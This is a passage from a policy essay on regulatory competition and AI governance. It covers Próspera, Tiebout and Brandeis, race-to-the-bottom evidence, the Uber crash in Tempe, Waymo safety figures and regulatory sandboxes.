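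A host could avoid part of the problem by guaranteeing property and taxes for decades while keeping the right to change safety rules. Investors would worry that the government might use safety as an excuse, so the contract could let independent experts decide whether a danger was real. The host could also set an expiry date, as many AI sandboxes do. Long guarantees are especially hard to manage when technology changes quickly. Honduras signed its agreement with Próspera in March 2021, about 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even under the agreement's own ten-year term, Honduras would remain bound until 2032.

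### Who agreed to the risk?

Próspera answers complaints about democracy by saying that nobody has to join. Residents sign a contract before they move in, and anyone who dislikes the rules can leave. The zone says this keeps its government accountable. This is a serious argument as far as residents are concerned, since most citizens of ordinary countries never signed a contract accepting their government's rules.

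The right to leave doesn't help the neighbours much. Some residents of Crawfish Rock, the village beside Próspera, say that nobody consulted them properly. They also feared for their homes, because the ZEDE law allowed the state to expropriate land for a zone. Próspera says it will take in only land whose owners agree. But a villager who never joined the zone would have to give up their home to leave, and would still breathe the smoke if a factory in the zone caught fire.

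The zones were a central issue in Honduras's national elections of 2021 and 2025, according to Tercera Información, and the winners came from opposite sides of the dispute over them. A 50-year guarantee would outlast a dozen such elections, so most of the voters living under it would never have had a chance to approve it.

### Losses larger than the insurer

The zone's other answer is that insurance and liability put a price on risk. Neighbours don't need a vote on a factory if its owner has to pay for any damage, and the owner will be careful because accidents are expensive. Insurers can also respond to news faster than a legislature, because most policies renew every year. An insurer that learns of a danger can raise its price or withdraw at renewal, even while the state's guarantee stops the government from changing the rules.

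This works for boilers, which explode often enough for insurers to learn the odds and cheaply enough for them to pay. It fails when the damage could be greater than the firm and its insurer can cover. If an accident has a yearly probability p and would cause a loss L, and they can pay at most K between them, their expected bill is

p × min(L, K)

whereas the expected harm is p × L. Suppose a laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and it and its insurer could pay $100 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but their expected bill is only $100,000. A safety measure that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm, yet it would save them just $50,000, so they have no financial reason to buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

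When a loss exceeds what an insurer can pay, either victims go without the remainder or taxpayers cover it. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japanese law required the plant's operator, Tepco, to have 120 billion yen of cover. By the end of 2023, the government estimated that compensation alone would come to about 9 trillion yen, more than seventy times as much, and the state had had to keep Tepco from failing so that it could pay.

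A zone could demand enough insurance to cover the worst case. But no insurer would sell that much for some activities, so the requirement would effectively ban them without debate. An insurer also can't estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened any better than a ministry can. If it guesses too low, the policy will be cheap and the activity will look safe.

People abroad are in the weakest legal position. A patient in Próspera has a contract, a known defendant and an arbitrator. Someone in another country who caught a disease that escaped from a Próspera laboratory would have no contract, and would first have to prove where the disease came from.

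## Does competition between jurisdictions drive standards down?

Próspera tried to attract clinics by letting them choose their own rules. Whether this kind of competition is healthy depends on whether other places copy the rules that work or loosen their own for fear of losing clinics.

### The case for competition

If a government asks people what public goods such as parks and police are worth to them, they have a reason to understate the value and hope that others will pay. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout argued that people show what they want by choosing where to live. A family with children moves to a town that spends a lot on schools, and a golfer moves to one with a municipal course. The more towns there are and the more they differ, the closer each household can get to what it wants. The same argument applies to rules about risk, such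 as those on experimental drugs.

Tiebout's classic argument for competing jurisdictions assumes that people can move freely, know how the towns differ, have many to choose from, and live on dividends, so that they don't depend on a local job. It also assumes that no town's services help or harm another town, though Tiebout acknowledges that such spillovers exist. A town gains if its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers if its neighbour's policing is poor. Where these effects are large, Tiebout thinks the towns may need to run the service together.

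Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932) makes a different argument, that letting states experiment is a way to learn which policies work. Oklahoma required a licence to start an ice business and could refuse one if the area didn't need another plant. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Brandeis admitted that nobody knew whether limiting competition would help in the Depression, but thought this was a reason to let a state find out. One state could act as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country". This was plausible for ice, because Oklahoma's licensing law could do little harm to people in other states.

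Kevin Frazier applies both arguments to AI in The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*. If one state's law determines how companies build models for the whole country, Americans elsewhere can't escape it by moving or vote out the officials responsible. Frazier would rather have companies offer competing policies and let users choose among them. A start-up can have more users than Wyoming has residents. It can measure a new safeguard's effects and quickly drop one that fails, whereas states often leave failed laws in force. Frazier concedes that this needs a competitive market, and that a company may hide a safeguard that helps the public but hurts its business. To address this, Frazier suggests sandboxes in which companies get looser rules in return for sharing data.

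*Regulatory Markets* (2026) builds on a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in regulation. AI companies would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which would compete for their business. The government would license these regulators and set the results they must achieve, so they could compete on methods but not by accepting more harm.

That last condition matters because AI also affects people who do not use it. A user who dislikes a chatbot's policies can switch to another, but that option does not help someone who receives a scam email the chatbot wrote.

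### Too few experiments, and the wrong ones

Even when experiments harm nobody elsewhere, self-governing places may run too few of them. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two districts that can each try a new policy. A trial costs k and succeeds with probability p. A successful policy is worth 1 to a district, and the other district can copy it.

Suppose that k is 0.3 and p is 0.5, and that both districts want the same kind of policy. A district on its own should run a trial, because it pays 0.3 for an expected gain of 0.5. But if its neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is

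p(1 − p) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

which is less than the cost of 0.3, so the district waits and copies. Yet both districts could have used a success from the second trial, which makes it worth 0.5 to the two of them together. They should have run it.

Districts that want different things have less reason to wait for each other's trials, because a policy designed for one suits the other less well. Callander and Harstad find that a district may therefore deliberately test a policy its neighbour won't want to copy, even if that policy isn't quite what the district itself wants, so that the neighbour has to run its own trial. Both would be better off testing more similar policies, but neither can commit to doing so.

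Their remedy is a central government that stays out at first and later imposes one policy on every district. Districts then compete to have their own policy chosen, which gives them a reason to run trials and to test policies that others could accept. Stanford GSB (2015) gives the example of American health reform, which adopted elements of a Massachusetts scheme. The remedy helps most when trials usually fail. If most succeed, a district may pay for a successful trial and still have to adopt its neighbour's policy.

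*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* finds that free-riding can even encourage variety when there are many policies to try, because a local government learns more by testing something new than by repeating its neighbour's trial. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, add that risk aversion also discourages states from experimenting.

These models leave out experiments that harm neighbours, and with AI that harm could compound the free-rider problem. A government that loosens its rules keeps most of the new business but may share the harm with the rest of the world. If it also pays for careful monitoring, everyone else can use the results for free. It therefore has a reason to permit a lot and spend little on monitoring. Callander and Harstad's remedy also needs a central government, and there is none above countries.

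### A game with two jurisdictions

A small game shows when loose rules become tempting. Two jurisdictions each choose strict or lax AI rules. Going lax brings in business worth 4 and causes harm of 10. A share s of that harm falls at home and the rest falls on the other jurisdiction. Whatever the other one does, going lax therefore changes a jurisdiction's own result by

4 − 10s

and it goes lax when 10s is below 4. The table shows the results when s is 0.2, with A's result first.

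| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| A is lax | 2, −8 | −6, −6 |

Each jurisdiction does better by going lax, whatever the other chooses. So both go lax and end at −6, although both could have had 0. If s is 0.8, going lax does 8 in harm at home for a gain of 4, so neither does it.

A penalty can have the same effect as keeping the harm at home. When s is 0.2, a jurisdiction gains 4 − 2 = 2 by going lax. A penalty of 3 turns that gain into a loss of 1, so the jurisdiction stays strict. Provided that somebody can impose it, the penalty only has to exceed the gain of 2, which is much less than the 8 needed to compensate outsiders for the harm.

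In this game, A's gain doesn't depend on B's rules, so the jurisdictions aren't really competing. Competition can lead both to loosen their rules and end up worse off, even when all the harm is local. Suppose the harm is local and only 3, and 3 of the 4 in gains is business taken from the other jurisdiction. If only A goes lax, A nets 1 and B loses 3. B can win its business back by going lax too. Each then has 1 in new business and 3 in harm, for a net of −2. That is worse than the 0 they started with, but B still prefers it to losing 3.

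Keeping harm inside a zone is therefore not enough to prevent a race to the bottom. Whether one occurs also depends on how easily business can move and who decides where it goes.

### Company law in Delaware

Company law is a good place to look for competition that lowers standards, because a company can change its legal home with little more than paperwork and a shareholder vote. An American company can register in any state, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Managers usually propose the move, so a state might win business by protecting them from their shareholders. The legal scholar William Cary warned in 1974 that Delaware was leading a race among states to lower standards in this way.

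Eldar and Magnolfi (2020), in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, tested the idea on public companies between 1995 and 2013. Their working-paper version describes more than 80,000 yearly observations of about 8,700 companies. They treated each state's law as a product with features, such as protection against takeovers, and estimated which features companies wanted. Most companies stay incorporated in the same state out of inertia, which could be mistaken for satisfaction with its law. Eldar and Magnolfi therefore also estimated how often companies reconsider where to incorporate, and inferred preferences mainly from those occasions.

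The average company disliked laws that shield managers, and large companies owned mostly by institutions such as pension funds disliked them most. Eldar and Magnolfi calculated that Delaware would lose about 11 percent of its market share and $35 million to $70 million a year in taxes if it adopted stronger protections against takeovers. Nevada attracted companies by exempting managers from liability, but most were small and had few institutional investors.

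Over this period, competition seems to have supported Delaware's standards more than it weakened them, probably because investors can pay less for a company's shares, or refuse to buy them, if its managers have chosen a lax law. Consistent with this, *Explaining Delaware's Dominance* (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2025) finds that institutional ownership and acquisitions account for the rise in Delaware's market share from 1980 to 2010.

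But Bar-Gill, Barzuza and Bebchuk predict in *The Market for Corporate Law* that competition will produce good rules except on matters that strongly affect managers' private benefits. Recent events roughly fit this exception. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and that June Tesla moved its legal home to Texas. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling shareholder. *Should Corporate Law Go Private* (2025) explains this change partly by interest-group politics.

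It is unclear how serious the threat to Delaware was. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies were registered there in 2024, and that only 18 Delaware companies proposed leaving between January and October 2025. But *DExit* (2026) reports that Delaware's share of companies going public fell from over 80 percent in 2022–2024 to just under 62 percent in 2025, with nearly 17 percent choosing Nevada. The latest update of Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*, which runs to mid-2026, adds twelve more departures by large public companies, most of them to Texas.

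According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, founders or controlling shareholders ran most of the public companies that proposed leaving Delaware between January 2024 and March 2026. Competition favoured outside investors when they had the most influence over where companies registered, but Delaware's recent changes favour founders, who can now credibly threaten to move their companies elsewhere.

States may also compete less than either side assumes. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argued that no state except Delaware had much to gain from company registrations, so the others hardly tried to attract them. That description no longer fits Texas, which opened a specialised business court in 2024 and rewrote parts of its company law in 2025.

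For AI, the most important difference is that shareholders can demand a higher return for the risks they accept, or sell their shares. A hospital that an AI model breaks into can do neither, because it has no stake in the developer.

### Taxes and factories

Corporate tax looks more like a race to the bottom. The average headline rate in the rich countries of the OECD fell from nearly 50 percent in the early 1980s to under 35 percent in 2001. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied data from 21 of these countries for 1982 to 1999 and found that a typical country cut its rate by slightly under 0.7 percentage points when the others cut their average rate by one point. Countries responded this way only when capital could move freely between them, which suggests that they were competing for investment and not just following a fashion.

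A response of 0.7 makes cuts larger, but it doesn't push rates all the way to zero. If every country had its own reasons to cut by one point, their reactions to each other would turn this into a cut of

1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 points

and then stop. Headline rates also exaggerate the loss. Many governments removed deductions when they cut rates, and corporate tax revenue in the OECD did not fall as a share of GDP. (A global minimum tax now aims to limit further cuts.)

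Factories are harder to move than profits, but strict rules move some of them too. Michael Greenstone studied the American Clean Air Act, which from the 1970s placed tougher rules on factories in counties with dirty air. He compared polluting industries in those counties with the same industries in cleaner ones. Over 15 years, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output relative to the others. Some of that work moved to other counties, so these figures overstate the loss to the country, but they show that the rules affected where companies produced.

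Some production also went abroad. Rema Hanna found that the same law led the American multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by about 5 percent and their foreign output by about 9 percent. The heaviest polluters did not particularly favour poor countries, which they might have done if they were looking for the weakest rules.

Evidence that companies move doesn't prove that governments loosen their rules to keep them. David Konisky examined how American states enforced federal pollution laws and found that they responded to the states they competed with for investment. In a race to the bottom, states would loosen enforcement when their rivals did and ignore rivals that became stricter, but Konisky didn't find this one-sided pattern. One possible reason is that the federal government sets minimum standards for the states, whereas countries competing over AI have no common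 minimum.

### When strict rules spread

Competition can also push standards up. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect", after the state's rules on car exhaust. California's rules were stricter than other states', but carmakers met them to keep selling in such a large market. Once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. Other states adopted California's standards, and in 1990 Congress raised national standards to roughly the same level.

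However, California needs federal permission to set these rules. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled that permission for several newer standards, including a phase-out of new petrol cars, and California sued. A national law overriding state AI laws could limit California's influence over AI in the same way.

In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become global standards without any treaty. Bradford thinks this requires a large market, officials capable of enforcing the rules, and a willingness to make strict ones. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as sales to European consumers. And it must be cheaper for a company to make one product for the whole world than a separate version for Europe.

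Phone chargers meet that last condition well. After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple switched its phones to USB-C everywhere. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has had more mixed results. Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect in May 2018 until six months after. Websites cut back their connections to outside technology companies, many of which collect data on visitors, and this included sites that the law didn't cover. But in spring 2018 Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which put them outside the GDPR's reach.

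AI could follow either example, depending on whether developers meet the EU's rules by changing the model for everyone or by changing only the paperwork and features for Europe. A developer that doesn't need European customers can ignore the rules.

### Four futures for AI rules

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, treat these choices as a game between governments and companies. In each country, the government decides whether to regulate. Companies can comply, try to evade the rules, or leave the market. If they try to evade the rules, the government can step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion. When many governments and companies play at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes.

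| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
| Harmonisation | Governments agree on common rules, often with companies' support | Review of international mergers |
| Unilateral imposition | One large market's rules become the world's | USB-C chargers |
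| Fragmentation | Companies make separate products or abandon markets | China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems |

They expect something close to the last, "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules for matters such as computing power and training data, and cooperate with allies when it benefits them. They think a Brussels effect is unlikely for now, because governments see AI as a question of national power. They worry most about a kind of harmonisation in which companies persuade governments everywhere to adopt equally weak rules.

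Countries can have different rules without any of them loosening their own, so fragmentation doesn't necessarily lead to a race to the bottom. Lancieri and colleagues saw President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which reversed some of the previous administration's AI safety measures, as a decisive move towards what business wanted. But the federal bills now under discussion would give the government more power over developers.

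### Does loosening the rules help a country win?

Governments often justify loose AI rules by pointing to a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead, and argues that it fails even if national security is the only goal. The result looks like the bottom right corner of the game, where each side loosens its rules for its own advantage and both end up worse off.

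Abiri first argues that a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, loosening the rules gives a country only a brief advantage. This is the strongest part of the argument, but if capabilities spread within months, one country's caution also delays a dangerous capability by only months, unless other countries are cautious too. People who expect AI to speed up its own development may think that even a few months' lead is very valuable.

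The second point is that good regulation needn't slow innovation. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. If the same is true of AI, the gain from going lax is smaller than governments suppose. With a gain of 1 instead of 4 in the game, a jurisdiction goes lax only if less than a tenth of the harm falls at home. But this evidence comes from factories, and Abiri's claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" leaves out the subsidies that both carmakers received.

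Abiri's third point is that, without safeguards, the same systems meant to protect a country can help others spread propaganda or make biological weapons, and can eventually lead to a complete loss of control over AI. In the game's terms, Abiri thinks governments have underestimated s, because much of the harm will come back to them. If so, better evidence about the dangers could make some governments stricter even without penalties from abroad. It would do less to change the policy of a small country that expects to gain a lot of business and suffer only a small share of the harm from a global disaster.

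### How companies press local governments

Competition can weaken rules even if no company relocates. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that American states are easy for the technology industry to influence because they want its investment and often lack the money and expertise to resist its lobbying. Companies play states off against each other and ask the federal government to override state laws they dislike. In August 2024, for example, the American Bankers Association and 21 state associations asked the Treasury to override state AI rules on banking.

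Companies also draft legislation. Workday, a Californian company that sells software for hiring and managing staff, circulated a model AI bill among California's legislators in March 2024. According to Wu, passages from it appeared word for word in bills in California, Illinois, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and Washington. Workday favours rules that require companies to assess the risks of their software. Wu thinks such rules give consumers little protection, because a company can often complete the assessment without changing anything. Six states that use the same text also test fewer different policies than Brandeis would have hoped, and they may share the same mistakes.

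Judging by the number of bills alone, states don't seem to be retreating from AI regulation. Legislators in at least 31 states introduced more than 190 AI bills in 2023, over five times as many as in 2022, and nearly 750 were under consideration by November 2024. But only 29 of the 2023 bills became law, and the number of bills doesn't measure how strict they are.

Wu sees a partly similar pattern in China, where local governments have some freedom over AI policy and technology companies help shape the rules, though the central government can overrule a province that goes too far.

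### Threats to leave and actual departures

Warnings that AI companies will move to looser jurisdictions are more common than examples of companies doing so. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala writes that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move elsewhere, but he names no developer that has. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin later that year.

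California is a better test. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them and be able to shut them down. Wu reports that AI start-ups threatened to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which Wu interprets as partly an attempt to keep businesses from leaving. Newsom also objected that the bill would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, so it's hard to know how much the threats mattered.

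A year later Newsom signed the milder Senate Bill 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic remain based in San Francisco. The modest law didn't drive out the biggest companies, which depend on the engineers and investors there, though the stricter bill might have. But if the threats to leave helped defeat that bill, they weakened California's rules without any company having to move.

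Some companies have withheld products instead of moving. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed AI launches in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. But Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and Meta's dispute was over data protection, so neither delay measures the effect of the AI Act. Unlike a relocation, a delayed launch doesn't give another country a laboratory. Europeans wait longer for the product but avoid its risks in the meantime.

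Users can get around a local rule faster than companies can move. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also used tools for bypassing internet blocks much more, and many ChatGPT users apparently kept using it through another country.

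The evidence that governments have loosened or delayed AI rules is somewhat better, though their motives are hard to separate. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024 and voted to postpone it in August 2025, after businesses complained about the cost. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. That same week, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. But the Commission had prepared its plans before the speech, and it said it was dropping the proposal because member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree. The later delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules was also partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

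## What has happened where AI was tested under looser local rules?

In December 2016, Uber moved its self-driving test cars from California to Arizona in a dispute over a permit, which Arizona didn't require. AI developers have mostly only threatened to make such a move. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix.

### Uber leaves California

When Uber began testing in San Francisco that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Uber needed the same special permit as the 20 other companies testing self-driving technology. Uber disagreed because its cars couldn't yet drive continuously by themselves, though it advertised them as self-driving. After a week of talks, the department said it would revoke the registrations of all 16 cars. It invited Uber to apply for the permit, but Uber declined (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving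 cars from California to Arizona*). The permit doesn't seem to have been very burdensome. SFBay's *Uber's driverless cars leave California for Arizona* reports that the department's director called the process "simple" and offered to speed it up.

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, courted Uber on social media, saying, "California may not want you, but we do." A 2015 executive order already let companies test self-driving cars on Arizona's roads with or without a person inside, as long as someone could direct the car if necessary. The order also set up an oversight committee, which met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. One member said the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without adding much safety. The state collected no information from the companies about how safely they were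 operating.

Uber got a permit to test in California in March 2017, and by the time of the crash it was testing in San Francisco again, as well as in Pittsburgh, Toronto and two Arizona cities. But the Tempe centre was large, with 40 cars and 254 vehicle operators.

### The crash in Tempe

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, hit her at 39 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

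| Seconds before impact | What happened in the car |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software changed its mind several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It decided that she was a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent, then held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
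| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Once a crash was unavoidable, the software would not brake hard just to make it less severe.

The Volvo had its own automatic braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

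The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Its cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage, even after occasional checks had caught 18 people breaking the phone policy in under a year. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan.

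The NTSB also noted that Herzberg was crossing illegally and had taken methamphetamine, which may have impaired her judgment. But Uber's operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers, so the company should have expected one. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. A system with a serious fault can keep a good record until the situation that exposes the fault coincides with a failure of the backup.

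Uber stopped testing everywhere the next day, and Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona a week later. Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family before the end of the month. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The harm was confined to Arizona, where officials could stop the testing and courts had jurisdiction over those involved, but Herzberg had never agreed to take part in the test.

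### What each state did next

The NTSB criticised Arizona for having no process to review safety before a trial began and for failing to create one after the crash. An order Ducey signed on 1 March 2018 required companies to file a written statement if they tested cars with nobody inside, but the state had no procedure for checking these statements. Uber didn't have to file anything because its car had an operator. Even after Arizona suspended Uber, other companies could go on testing as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that companies submit plans for preventing crashes and keeping operators attentive, and that a panel of experts review the plans.

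Arizona instead wrote much of Ducey's order into law in 2021, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company with a licensed driver in the car still needs no special approval. For a driverless car, the company must file a plan for dealing with the police and a statement that the car meets certain requirements, and the state can order the car off the road if either is missing. A 2026 bill, the Arizona Legislature's *autonomous vehicles; safety; data*, would require state approval of where and under what conditions a car operates, even with a driver inside, which is fairly close to what the NTSB had recommended.

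Pennsylvania learned more from the crash. It had no guidance when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh. It published some in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the events in Tempe had significantly influenced the guidance. Companies that want a permit must explain how they will keep operators attentive. To test above 25 miles per hour, they must use a second operator or give a lone operator enhanced training. The permits are voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied by late 2019, and officials had asked each one for more information before approving its application.

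So an accident in one state led another to improve its rules, as Brandeis hoped. But a federal investigator had to identify the lesson, because Arizona's own officials had gathered no data that would have revealed it.

California's permit might not have prevented the crash. The state required trained operators who watched the road, but it didn't require two per car, and Uber could have made the same mistakes in San Francisco. The NTSB pointed out that nobody had done a comprehensive study of which state rules work. California also required companies to report each time a human took over or the software gave up control. Critics thought this rule might backfire, because companies could improve their figures by letting the software continue in riskier situations.

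California has had serious accidents too. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her and dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country, including in Arizona. A strict regulator can sometimes protect people in places with looser rules, at least when a company fears for its reputation.

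California tightened its rules again in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to launch a commercial service. It must also prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather it drives in, so it no longer has to choose between doing nothing and suspending a permit.

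### How safe are driverless cars now?

The best evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in both states. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) adds that this result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and gives the results by city. Waymo's own published figures, which cover 271 million miles up to June 2026, show 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

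| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Difference according to Waymo | Difference in police-reportable crashes according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% (small sample) |

The two sources agree that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, but disagree about where their advantage is largest. The sources count different crashes, and Waymo also adjusts its figures for human drivers to account for unreported injuries and for the streets its cars use most. According to Waymo, its cars have similar injury rates in Phoenix and San Francisco, but human drivers' rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The percentages therefore don't measure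 how well Arizona's and California's rules work. Waymo also operates in both states, so Phoenix may benefit from safety work the company did to satisfy California.

Arizona's looser rules probably did bring the technology to the public sooner. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, while California allowed it to charge for such rides throughout San Francisco only in August 2023. If the cars prevent most injuries, a delay of almost three years has victims too, though the fleet of 2020 was small and had less of a record to justify trusting it. (Phoenix also has wide roads and little rain, which would have attracted Waymo under any rules.)

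The figures have gaps. Waymo counts about three crashes with serious injuries where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. But American drivers average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a confident comparison. The cars also drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, which should help fill that gap.

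The same arithmetic applies to California's test distances. Waymo puts the average rate for human drivers in its cities at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would have an 83 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car three times as dangerous would still have a 57 percent chance. Officials can identify only very dangerous cars from mileage alone, so identifying the others depends largely on how well they examine the safety case.

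### How a sandbox works

Arizona let any company test without asking what the company would do if something went wrong. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator and each company agree on this in advance. Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, based the idea on clinical drug trials, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025).

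A company first applies and agrees a plan with the regulator covering the product, the number of users or places, and the length of the trial. If the sandbox waives any rules, the agreement names them, and all other rules still apply. Kwon (2026), a South Korean patent attorney, describes this in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* as a conditional permit to experiment rather than a certificate of immunity. Korean companies must tell users that they are taking part in a trial and when the permission expires, and must pay for any damage they cause.

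The regulator then watches the trial and may allow it to expand in stages. In Utah's trial of Doctronic's prescription software, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software decides alone. This should catch common errors. But if the software wrongly renewed one prescription in 500, there would be about a 61 percent chance (0.998^250) that those 250 renewals would contain no errors, so someone has to keep checking afterwards.

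If a company breaks its conditions or someone gets hurt, the regulator can suspend the trial. Otherwise the trial ends on the agreed date, and the company must comply with the ordinary rules, persuade the government to change them, or stop. Kwon advises companies to decide before they apply what would count as success, how to record accidents and false alarms, what to do with the data afterwards, and when a change to the model requires a new review. The last point matters especially for AI because a software update can turn the product into something the regulator never approved.

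The main schemes differ a good deal in what they offer a company.

| Scheme | What the company is spared | What still applies | What it has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Enforcement of the laws named in its agreement | All other laws | Experience and data, which legislators may use to change the law |
| EU | Fines under the AI Act, if it follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith | The Act's requirements, and liability for harm to third parties | A report that regulators must take into account, but no presumption that the product complies |
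| South Korea | The rules named in its permit | All other duties, and liability for damage | Permanent permission, if the government changes the rule |
| Britain (finance) | Some of the regulator's own rules, in some cases | Acts of Parliament, and customers' rights to redress | Full authorisation, if it qualifies |

The EU's version is the least like a permissive zone, because it mostly helps companies understand and meet the rules. Próspera, which lets companies choose from a menu of rules, is the most like one.

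### Shopping around, and overworked regulators

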